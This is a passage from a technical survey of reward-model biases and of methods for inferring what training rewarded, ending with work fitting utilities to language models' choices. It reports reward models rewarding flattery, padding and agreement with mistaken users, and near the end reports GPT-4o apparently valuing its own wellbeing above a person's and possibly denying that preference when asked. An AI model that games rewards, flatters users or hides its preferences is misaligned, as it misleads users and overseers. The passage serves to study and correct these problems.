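| Greater length | Four reward models and three judges | They chose the longer version in 60% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| List instead of prose | The same seven | They chose the list in 90% of pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Position of the correct option in a list | Five reward models | Results varied by 2% to 28% with position | Fein and colleagues |
| Invented citation, or a claim that most people would give top marks | One judge | Each added at most 0.3 points out of 10 to the average score of one candidate's answers | Alazraki and colleagues |
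| Hedging ("I'm not entirely sure, but...") | Five reward models | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Fein and colleagues |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Five reward models | They favoured the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of questions | Fein and colleagues |

The last test uses only questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion, so an inability to identify the right answer can't explain the result.

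A judge model that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first, so researchers check for this by swapping them. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a standard measure, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same response after the swap. A reward model reads one response at a time, so Fein and colleagues instead tested the effect of order by moving the correct option around within a list of answers.

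*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers twelve biases, including those toward citations and claimed popularity. In one example, a response claims that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 and cites an invented reference work. In another, the judge reads that 90% of people believe the wrong response is better. To separate bias from error, Zhou and colleagues count only cases that the judge got right before the edit meant to trigger the bias. A judge that can't compare decimals will get the first example wrong with or without the citation.

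Self-preference is harder to measure, since a model's own answers may be better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared judges' verdicts with people's and found that some judges favoured certain models, but the data were too limited to show whether judges favour their own answers. Fein and colleagues looked for a related bias in reward models. They measured how much more probable a response is under one language model than under a panel of others, which indicates how closely it matches that model's style, and correlated this with reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, with some between 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction. They didn't edit the responses, so the correlations can't separate a model's style from what it tends to write about.

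Not every preference in these tests is a mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to compare the versions, and found that people liked lists too. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vague answers. The three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose flattering responses about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

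The percentages also don't measure the size of an effect. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points to any answer with a list. It will score the answer with the list higher in every perfectly matched pair. But if other differences between two ordinary answers usually move the score by 2 points, the list will rarely decide which answer scores higher. Training can still exploit such a small, reliable bonus. By the formula for the optimal policy, a bonus of 0.1 with a beta of 0.03 multiplies the odds of writing a list by about 28, if everything else is equal. A controlled pair therefore shows that a reward model responds to a feature, but to predict how much the feature matters in ordinary long responses, we also need to know the size of the effect and how often responses differ in that feature.

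### Generating explanations and testing them automatically

In most of the tests above, researchers chose the features in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest them. This explainer is given a question, two answers and which answer the reward model scored higher, and it describes specific behaviours that might explain the difference. For each suggestion, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

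The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's suggestions. He and colleagues then use direct preference optimisation, with suggestions that passed as the chosen examples and ones that failed as the rejected examples. Unlike rubric search, which rewards agreement with the scorer's choices, this rewards explanations that survive an intervention. The researchers tested it on 300 new pairs, with three suggestions for each. These are the results for one reward model, FsfairX, with a 4-billion-parameter explainer:

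| Source of the suggestions | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer before preference training | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer after preference training | 65% | 59% | 48% |

The 48% is the best result across three reward models and three explainers, and the lowest result after preference training is 38%. Even the best explainer fails on about half of its suggestions. Some passes may also be luck, because an edit that moved the score up or down at random would pass each half of the test 50% of the time, and both halves 25% of the time if the halves were independent. The test is useful for discarding bad explanations, but one pass on one pair is weak evidence for a general preference.

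Predictions based on the explanations also matched the reward model's original choice 92% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o's explanations. This is an easier test, because the explainer is told which answer won. An explanation would do well if it described any trait found only in the winning answer, whether or not that trait affected the score.

He and colleagues then applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and grouped the suggestions that passed into six suspicious preferences. The model appears to reward padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's details, extra topics, assertive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty. One example of assertive phrasing changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". The example of precise uncertainty adds "with roughly 80–90% confidence". Nothing in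 the question supports that figure, so the edit changes the content as well as the style.

The researchers list plain, direct answers among the same reward model's general preferences, which seems to conflict with a preference for padding and extra topics. The model could have both preferences in different contexts, but a list that leaves out those contexts won't predict which of two new answers scores higher.

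To reduce the six preferences, He and colleagues took pairs of responses with known human choices and rewrote the rejected response to include one of the suspicious features. They trained the reward model to keep scoring the chosen response higher. For comparison, they trained it on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives scores on JudgeBiasBench and on RewardHackBench, which tests whether tricks such as flattery and broken reasoning mislead a reward model.

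| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

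Ordinary data alone achieved 60% to 70% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The discovered features made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, though the Skywork model hardly changed. On JudgeBench, which tests general judging ability, FsfairX gained 1.7 points, while RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 and the Skywork model lost 0.4.

### Editing a reward model's dependence on a feature

Retraining is one remedy. Another is to edit the reward model directly, as Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do in *BiasReducer*. Many reward models compute their score in a simple last step:

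r(x) = w · h(x) + b

Here h(x) is a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response inside the model, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. BiasReducer changes only w. For a feature such as length, it finds a direction C in which h(x) tends to move as responses get longer, then replaces w with

w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C

If λ is 1, then w′ · C is zero, and moving a response's representation along C no longer affects the score. If λ is 0.5, half of the effect remains.

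Liu and colleagues find C by training a small network to measure each feature from h(x). They train it on natural differences between responses and on versions they deliberately lengthened or shortened. They choose the λ that changes scores the most without reducing accuracy on held-out human preferences by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly the reward varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies one edit or combines several.

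Combined edits improved five reward models on all three benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. Average accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench-Hard and by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. On Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human choices in which style conflicts with the preferred response, it rose from 33%, which is much worse than chance, to 51%, which is about chance.

The ranking step doesn't use people's preferences in the new dataset, so it can't distinguish a bias from a justified dependence. If users in that dataset ask for detailed explanations and the longer answers really are better, reward will vary strongly with length, and the method may select length for removal. The limit on lost accuracy protects only against damage on the original data.

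Fein and colleagues tested a closely related edit. They subtracted the average representation of normal correct answers from that of long ones to get a direction for length, then deleted that direction from h(x). When the last step is linear, deleting the direction from h(x) gives the same scores as deleting it from w. For the DeBERTa-based model, the correlation between reward and length on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

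The edit didn't work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other problem. They conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals inside the reward model, and warn that correcting one feature may shift the bias to a correlated feature.

Liu and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They used an edited RM-Mistral-7B to train two small language models, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their answers as less sycophantic and less wordy, with about the same quality. But an overall sycophancy rating can fall even if the model also becomes less likely to agree with users who are right. Scoring answers to users who are right and users who are wrong separately, as Fein and colleagues did, would show whether BiasReducer avoids that trade-off.

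## Recovering a reward from the trained model's outputs

BiasReducer needs a reward model's weights, and even the simplest test in the previous section needs its scores. Developers often keep both private, so an outsider who wants to know what training rewarded has to work backwards from the policy. If the policy's probabilities are available, the outsider can convert them into a reward with a short formula. With only the policy's text, they can use inverse reinforcement learning to search for a reward under which that text would be close to the best choice.

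### The log-ratio reward

Taking logarithms of the optimal policy under KL-penalised training, π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the formula in this form. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

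r(A) − r(B) = β · [ log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − log( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) ]

Suppose that the policy writes A with probability 0.02 and B with probability 0.01, that the reference model's probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, and that beta is 0.1. The difference in reward is

0.1 · (log 2 − log 0.5) = 0.1 · log 4 ≈ 0.14

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.14 means that raters pick A about 53% of the time. Training has turned odds of 1 to 2 into odds of 2 to 1 because of this slight preference. With a beta of 1, the same four probabilities would imply a difference of 1.39, which means that raters pick A 80% of the time.

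Rafailov and colleagues devised the formula for training. They insert the log ratio into the Bradley-Terry model in place of a score, then adjust the policy until it predicts the recorded choices. The policy and its reference model together then act as a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality. Among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one equals β · log(π / π_ref) with no added term, the one for which Z(x) is 1. An investigator who calculates the log ratio gets that version. A positive value therefore means that training made the response more likely, but the original reward model may not have given it a positive score.

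### What the inversion assumes

Direct preference optimisation trains a policy by fitting the log ratio to the choices. When the developer instead uses reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, the formula holds only if training reaches the optimum.

An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that training often doesn't produce an optimal policy. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the known reward, and compared algorithms by the reward they achieved at each level of KL divergence. An optimal policy, whatever its beta, achieves the highest reward possible at its level of divergence. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm, achieved less reward than direct preference optimisation at the same divergence, even when it trained on the classifier's own scores. Its policies were therefore not optimal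 for any beta, and recovering a reward from them would give something other than the classifier's scores.

The error is likely to be worst for rare responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts probabilities using responses the policy has sampled. If a response has a probability of one in a billion and training draws a million samples, the reward model almost certainly never scores it. Training on other responses will still change its probability, and the formula will convert that side effect into a reward.

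Rare words cause a related difficulty. If training raises one word's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ and another's from 0.2 to 0.4, the log ratios are 6.9 and 0.69, although no reader would notice the first change. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares several alternatives. One replaces any log-probability below −20 with −20, which reduces the first word's ratio to zero. Another multiplies the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.21 for the second word and almost zero for the first. The researchers tested these measures on a version of Gemma 2 2B in which they had made a known change using 360 prompt-response pairs, and the measure weighted by average probability detected that change. However, a weighted measure is not the reward in the formula, because it combines how strongly training favoured a word with how often the models use it.

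The formula also requires beta and the reference model. A wrong beta rescales the differences between responses but keeps their order, as the example showed. A wrong reference model is more damaging. If the investigator's substitute gives B a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.02, the inferred difference drops from 0.14 to 0.07, and with a probability of 0.005 it drops to zero. Rafailov and colleagues did not have the original model for Anthropic's dialogue data, so they built a substitute by fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses. An approximate reference model is often good enough for training, but when an investigator uses one to infer preferences, every error in it appears as a preference.

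### Training in several stages

Most current models go through several rounds of training, which the formula doesn't allow for. Suppose that a developer first trains a model π₀ on reward r₁ with penalty β₁, then trains the result on reward r₂ with penalty β₂, using the first-stage model as the new reference. If both stages reach their optimum, the final policy π₂ satisfies

log( π₂ / π₀ ) = r₁ / β₁ + r₂ / β₂ + a constant for the prompt

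The log ratio is the sum of the two rewards, each divided by its own beta. Suppose the first reward model scores a warm reply 1 point above a plain one, with a beta of 0.5, and the second scores the plain reply 0.3 points higher, with a beta of 0.1. The warm reply gains 2 from the first stage and loses 3 in the second, for a total of −1. An investigator who has only the first and last models, and assumes a single stage with a beta of 0.1, infers a mild preference of 0.1 points for plain replies. This matches neither reward model, since the first scored the warm reply much higher and the second scored the plain reply higher by three times the inferred amount.

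An investigator who had the model from between the two stages could invert each stage separately, but developers who release weights often publish the pretrained and final models without the ones in between. Some stages have no reward. Fine-tuning on example answers, for instance, changes the probabilities of many responses, and the formula treats each change as a preference. If a developer made the policy by merging specialist models, there may be no reference model and beta for which the formula is correct.

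A log-ratio reward may generalise badly even when it fits its training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward models, which can be trained with the same data, loss function and starting model. The log-ratio rewards tended to do worse on new data, especially data unlike the training set, and both theory and experiments indicated that they rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens. An investigator should therefore trust the log ratio most for responses similar to those in training, and check whether a paraphrase receives a similar value.

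### A reward without a reference model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that anyone can extract a reward from any model trained to predict text, with no reference model and no preference data. They treat the training text as the behaviour of an expert, and assume that the expert's choices are optimal for an unknown reward plus a bonus for variety. Under that assumption, they prove that the model's logits, the raw numbers it converts into token probabilities, can serve as estimates of the total reward that follows from writing each token. Subtracting the value of the next position gives a reward for the token alone:

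r(s, a) = α · log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, s′ is the text with that token added, V is the value expected from a position onwards and α is the weight on variety. In a sum over a whole response, each V cancels with the next one, and only the first remains:

r(response) = α · log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

This is the log-ratio reward for a reference model that assigns equal probability to all responses. It scores a response by how probable it is, so frequent text gets a high reward regardless of quality. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to learn about the misconception but not to assert it half the time. If the misconception and the truth are equally common in the training text, this reward scores them equally.

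Log-probability also depends on a response's length. A response of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a log-probability of −6.9, while one of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has −10.5. The shorter response scores higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. The theory assumes that all responses have the same length.

Li and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, where a reward model must identify the better of two responses. They extracted the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with four trained reward models, of which Skywork-Reward was the best.

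| Reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from Qwen | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |

The extracted reward did much better than Skywork on chat and somewhat worse on everything else. Their reported averages are too close to show which is better overall. The averages may also not be comparable, because Skywork's four domain scores average 70.1%, as reported, while the extracted reward's average about 71.5%, which differs from its reported figure. Li and colleagues describe their results as initial. Instruction-tuned models have also usually had some preference training, so part of the performance may come from human preferences rather than from text prediction alone.

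The extracted reward changes with the prompt. Li and colleagues found that Qwen picked the preferred response in 76.9% of academic pairs when given instructions suited to academic writing, but in only 30.4% of the same pairs when given instructions for entertainment. This flexibility is useful in a reward model, but an investigator has to specify the instructions before asking what reward a language model encodes.

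They also prove a guarantee that weakens as responses get longer. If the model's log-probability for every token is within ε of the expert's, the preference probability computed from the extracted reward is off by at most αHε / 2 for a pair of responses, where H is the response length in tokens. With α = 1, ε = 0.01 and H = 100, each response's reward can be off by 1, so the difference between two rewards can be off by 2. That is enough to turn a true preference of 73% into one of 27%.

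Li and colleagues observe that repeating the extraction achieves nothing, because a policy trained on its own extracted reward is already optimal for the reward that a second extraction would yield. The log ratio is circular in the same way, since any policy, even one with random weights, is optimal for the reward calculated from it. The calculation therefore never fails, and its success is not evidence that training used anything like that reward. Checking this requires other evidence, such as tests on a model whose reward the researchers chose.

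### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal, or nearly so, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Requiring optimality isn't enough on its own, because a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal. Maximum-margin methods also require the observed behaviour to earn more reward than the alternatives, by as wide a gap as possible.

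*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied such a method to small language models trained to be less toxic. Its reward model scores a text o as w · h(o) + b, like the reward models that BiasReducer edits, and the task is to find w and b. In outline, the procedure chooses weights of limited size that score the trained policy's text as far as possible above text from alternative policies. It then finds a policy that scores well under those weights, adds it to the alternatives, and repeats until the new policy no longer scores much below the trained one.

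The first test of the method used sentences that end in a single adjective. A small model produced 151 toxic adjectives in 500 completions before reinforcement learning and none afterwards. The method recovered a reward from samples of the model's text before and after this training. The reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, which corresponds to about 80% accuracy on a balanced set.

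For the main experiments, they trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. To recover that reward, they froze the language model and trained only the linear layer, with a loss that penalised ranking a toxic text above a non-toxic one more heavily than it rewarded the reverse. They used 2,000 sentences with human toxicity labels and reserved 500 of them for testing. They describe the demonstrations as perfect, and they seem to have used the labelled sentences in place of text generated by the models before and after training. If so, the task was close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier.

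| | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Main reported accuracy on human labels | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| Toxic test sentences identified | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| Non-toxic test sentences identified | 99.2% | 74.0% |
| Test accuracy implied by these two rates | 74.6% | 84.6% |

The main figures are higher than the detailed test results imply, by nearly 10 points for the smaller model. More importantly, they measure agreement with people, while the aim was to recover the classifier used as the reward. The reward recovered from the larger model agreed with that classifier on 72.0% of test sentences. A failed run of the smaller model, which labelled every sentence non-toxic, agreed with it on 64.2%, so the successful recovery was only about 8 points better than a constant answer.

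Joselowitz and colleagues found that the recovered rewards slightly outperform the known one on human labels, which they present as a success. It is one for someone who wants a better toxicity filter, but an investigator wants to know what training rewarded, including any mistakes. If the classifier used in training missed some kinds of insult, training did not penalise them, and a recovered reward that does is wrong about how the policy was trained.

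They also edited sentences to see how the rewards responded. Removing an insult from the end of a request to stop changing a Wikipedia page raised the known reward from 1.28 to 4.13. The reward recovered from the 410M model also rose, from −8.74 to −2.27, but it was still negative even though the edited sentence was harmless. The reward recovered from the 70M model barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.39.

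As a final check, they trained new policies on the recovered rewards. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the 70M model's rate of toxic continuations was 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% with the known reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the 410M model, the rates were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The known reward had little effect on the 410M model, so its result was easy to match.

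The method also depends on how much training has changed the policy, because comparing text from before and after training provides little information when the two are nearly the same. In separate runs where reinforcement learning had barely reduced toxicity, the reward recovered from the 70M model identified none of the toxic test sentences, and the reward recovered from the 410M model identified 18.4%.

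### A distribution over rewards

One of these runs produced 60 versions of the reward, one after each pass of training. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently, with some giving large penalties to toxic sentences and others giving large bonuses to non-toxic ones. All the versions come from one training run on one set of labels, so the variation reflects how little the data constrain the reward, not differences between people. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest instead that the versions reflect the variety of human preferences.

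Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate this uncertainty directly and use a more realistic design. They trained models against a toxicity classifier, then had the original and trained versions of each model continue the same prompts for about 20 tokens. The investigator's data are the resulting pairs of continuations, o⁺ from the trained model and o⁻ from the original. Most of the models have between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and the largest is Llama 3.1 8B.

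The reward is again linear, with weights θ on a frozen representation φ(o). Instead of looking for the best weights, Bou and colleagues start with a bell curve centred on zero for every weight and update it using

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ( α · θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)) )

where σ turns a number into a probability and α sets how decisive the choices are. Weights that predict the observed pairs become more probable. The result is a distribution over rewards, wide where the pairs say little. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next.

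The recovered reward preferred the trained model's continuation in 75.2% of pairs for Llama 3.2 1B and 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the study was repeated with a reward for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. These figures measure how well the reward separates the trained model's text from the original's, which isn't quite the same as how well it recovers the toxicity score. On a set of high-risk prompts, only about 12% to 26% of the original models' continuations were toxic. Many pairs therefore probably contain no toxic text, and the reward may reflect other changes that training made to the model's style.

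They also compared a single round with five rounds for Llama 3.2 1B.

| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Toxic text ranked below non-toxic text (chance is 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Log of the distribution's volume (log-determinant) | −196 | −897 |

The distribution narrowed, but performance on pairs did not improve and recognition of toxic text improved only slightly. The drop of 701 in the log-determinant also makes the narrowing look larger than it is, because the log-determinant sums the log-variances of all the weights. Llama 3.2 1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each has a weight, the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by about 16%.

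Splitting the data into rounds can't resolve ambiguity by itself, because an exact calculation would give the same distribution from the same pairs whether it used them in one round or five. The difference must come from additional pairs or from the approximation that Bou and colleagues use to make the calculation feasible.

An investigator can still use the distribution to identify where not to trust the reward. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the continuations those prompts produced. The spread of rewards for a continuation scored 0.86 to 0.88 on this task, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier and 0.5 for guessing. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this spread and a text's distance from the training data. This is less informative because the spread of a linear reward grows with distance from the average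 by construction.

The last stage retrains the original model, using the average of the distribution as the reward. With the reward from the first round, the 1-billion-parameter Llama learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from rounds two to five, its text stayed fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the known reward. Retraining exposed the first-round failure, which accuracy on pairs would hardly have revealed. But success at this stage doesn't show that the recovered reward is the one the developer used, because very different rewards can train the same policy.

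### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Some of the ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of the policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2023) work out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data unchanged.

**Constants for each prompt.** Suppose one reward model scores a good medical answer 5 and a refusal 4, and scores a good joke 1 and a refusal to joke 0. Another scores the good response 1 and the refusal 0 on both prompts. Both lead to the same policy, because the policy only chooses between responses to the prompt it has received. Nobody can tell from its responses whether training rewarded medical answers more than jokes. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. The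 constants matter if the model can influence which prompt comes next, for example by steering a conversation.

**Shaping terms.** A developer can also move reward between the steps of a response without changing the total. For example, a two-step solution might earn 1 point if its final answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The developer could add 0.6 points for a promising first step, then subtract 0.6 at the end of any solution that began with one.

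| Solution | Original reward | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Promising start, correct answer | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |
| Promising start, wrong answer | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| Poor start, correct answer | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Every complete solution gets the same total reward under both schemes, so the optimal policy is the same. But someone examining the second scheme token by token might conclude that training rewarded good working for its own sake. The token rewards that Li and colleagues extract include shaping terms of this kind, V(s) − V(s′), and they acknowledge that even knowing the expert's policy fully wouldn't reveal the true reward. Their method can compare complete responses, but its token scores don't reliably show which words training rewarded.

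When two features always occur together in the data, the data can't show which one the reward depends on. If every polite response is long and every rude one is short, a reward of 2 points for politeness, 2 points for length, or 5 points for politeness minus 3 for length would fit equally well. But these rewards would give a short polite response 2, 0 and 5 points respectively. This problem may explain the fragments that Llama produced after the first round. Ordinary text from the trained model was both coherent and free of insults, so a reward that ignored coherence could still fit the pairs. Optimising that reward then produced text that was free of insults but incoherent.

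A distribution over rewards should show this uncertainty, but the approximation used by Bou and colleagues can hide it because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose the weights on politeness and length each start with a standard deviation of 1, and the data determine only their sum, to within 0.1. An increase in one weight can offset a decrease in the other, so each should keep a standard deviation of about 0.7. The best approximation with independent weights instead gives each a standard deviation of 0.1, even though the data haven't shown which feature matters.

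**Preferences and mistakes.** To infer a reward from behaviour, an investigator must assume something about how well the policy pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour alone can't separate the reward from how well the policy pursues it. For example, a model that always answers 86 to a sum whose correct answer is 76 might be pursuing correct answers and making a mistake, pursuing wrong answers competently, or writing 86 out of habit with no preference at all. All three explanations predict the same output. The paper also shows that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because explanations nobody would accept, such as a perfect planner whose only aim is to do whatever the model does, are about as simple as the sensible ones.

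Log-ratio rewards avoid part of this problem, because a mistake cancels out if the policy and its reference model make it equally often. They are still inaccurate where the policy failed to learn what was rewarded. Suppose that a reward model gives correct answers 2 points more than wrong ones, on easy and hard questions alike, and that beta is 0.5. The optimal policy would multiply the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e⁴, or about 55. The trained policy achieves this on easy questions, so the formula returns the full 2 points. On hard questions it rarely finds the correct answer, and the odds rise only from 0.10 to 0.12, so the formula returns 0.5 · log 1.2, or about 0.09 points. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the developer rewarded accuracy on easy questions and hardly cared about it on hard ones.

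Distinguishing a weak preference from a lack of ability requires either an assumption about the mistakes a model makes or evidence about what it can do. Some methods for fitting preferences to choices estimate preference and ability together, but they also need an assumption about mistakes.

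## Fitting preferences to a model's choices

An investigator who can read only a model's text can still infer its preferences from forced choices, in which the model must pick one of two options. After many such choices, the investigator fits a number, called a utility, to each option so that the difference between two utilities predicts which option the model will pick. The utilities describe the trained policy but don't identify the reward that produced it.

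The choice can be hypothetical, or the model may have to carry it out. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which are what people choose when the choice has real consequences for them. The same fitting methods work for both.

### From choices to utilities

Suppose an investigator offers a model three tasks: writing metaphors, sorting words and converting temperatures. Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, so the investigator shows each pair several hundred times and puts each task first half the time. These are invented results:

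| Task A | Task B | Picks A when A comes first | Picks A when A comes second | Average log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors | Sorting | 88% | 50% | (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 |
| Sorting | Temperatures | 82% | 38% | (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Metaphors | Temperatures | 92% | 62% | (2.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.5 |

The Bradley-Terry model needs one extra term, α, for the advantage of coming first:

P(first option chosen) = σ(u_first − u_second + α)

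where u is an option's utility and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The log-odds of picking A are u_A − u_B + α when A comes first and u_A − u_B − α when it comes second. Averaging them removes α and leaves the difference in utility. Half the gap between them is α, which is 1 for every pair here.

Only differences between utilities matter, so the investigator can set the utility of converting temperatures to 0. Sorting then gets 0.5 and metaphors 1.5. The investigator can use the third row to test these utilities, because the first two rows predict a difference of 1.5 between metaphors and temperatures. With hundreds of options, the investigator tests the utilities on held-out pairs.

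Pooling the choices from both orders is a simpler correction, but it understates how strong preferences are. The model picks metaphors over sorting in 69% of the pooled choices, whereas their utility difference of 1 would give 73% if there were no bias. If α were 5, the pooled figure would be 51%, and the model would look almost indifferent despite having the same preference.

No utilities can fit circular preferences, such as preferring metaphors to sorting, sorting to temperatures, and temperatures to metaphors. Researchers therefore measure incoherence by the share of three-option sets that produce these intransitive cycles. A model that picks at random has a rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. A model that always picks the first option has the same rate when the order is random. A high rate can therefore come from noise or position bias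 as well as from circular preferences.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use a Thurstonian model instead of Bradley-Terry. It treats the utility of an option as a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², and predicts

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every option has the same variance, the predictions are very close to those of Bradley-Terry. Separate variances allow for options that a model judges inconsistently. Suppose that A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −0.5, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5. A then beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 77% of the time. Bradley-Terry can't reproduce this, because it requires A to beat the weaker option more often. The Thurstonian model has about twice as many numbers to fit, which makes testing on held-out pairs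 more important.

### Preferences between states of the world

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". These are stated preferences, because the models did not receive the outcomes they chose. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly, so the researchers started with a random selection and then concentrated on pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had had few comparisons. They showed each pair in both orders and pooled the choices.

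More capable models gave more consistent answers. They expressed stronger preferences, and the share of cycles fell below 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted their choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues found several further trends as models became more capable:

- The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
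- A simple linear function of a model's internal activations predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.
- In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.
- Different models' utilities became more alike.

They conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" and that the models do more than repeat biases from their training data. The consistency is well supported, but it is weaker evidence for values. A model that ranked outcomes by how good they would sound to an average reader would also have few cycles and predictable choices. Its ranking would become more consistent with scale too, because a larger model understands the descriptions better. The linear function shows that a model's activations contain enough information to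 predict its choices, but not that the model uses this information when it acts.

The measured coherence also depends on the list of outcomes. Almost any consistent reader would rank receiving $10 above an asteroid impact, and a list with many such easy pairs produces few preference cycles. Accuracy measures only whether the utilities predict which outcome the model chooses, so a model can score well even if the strength of its preferences varies between prompts.

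The most widely alarming results are exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fit

U(N) = a · ln N + b

where N is the quantity. They then work out what quantities of two goods have equal utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o trades about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o may deny such a preference when someone asks about it directly.

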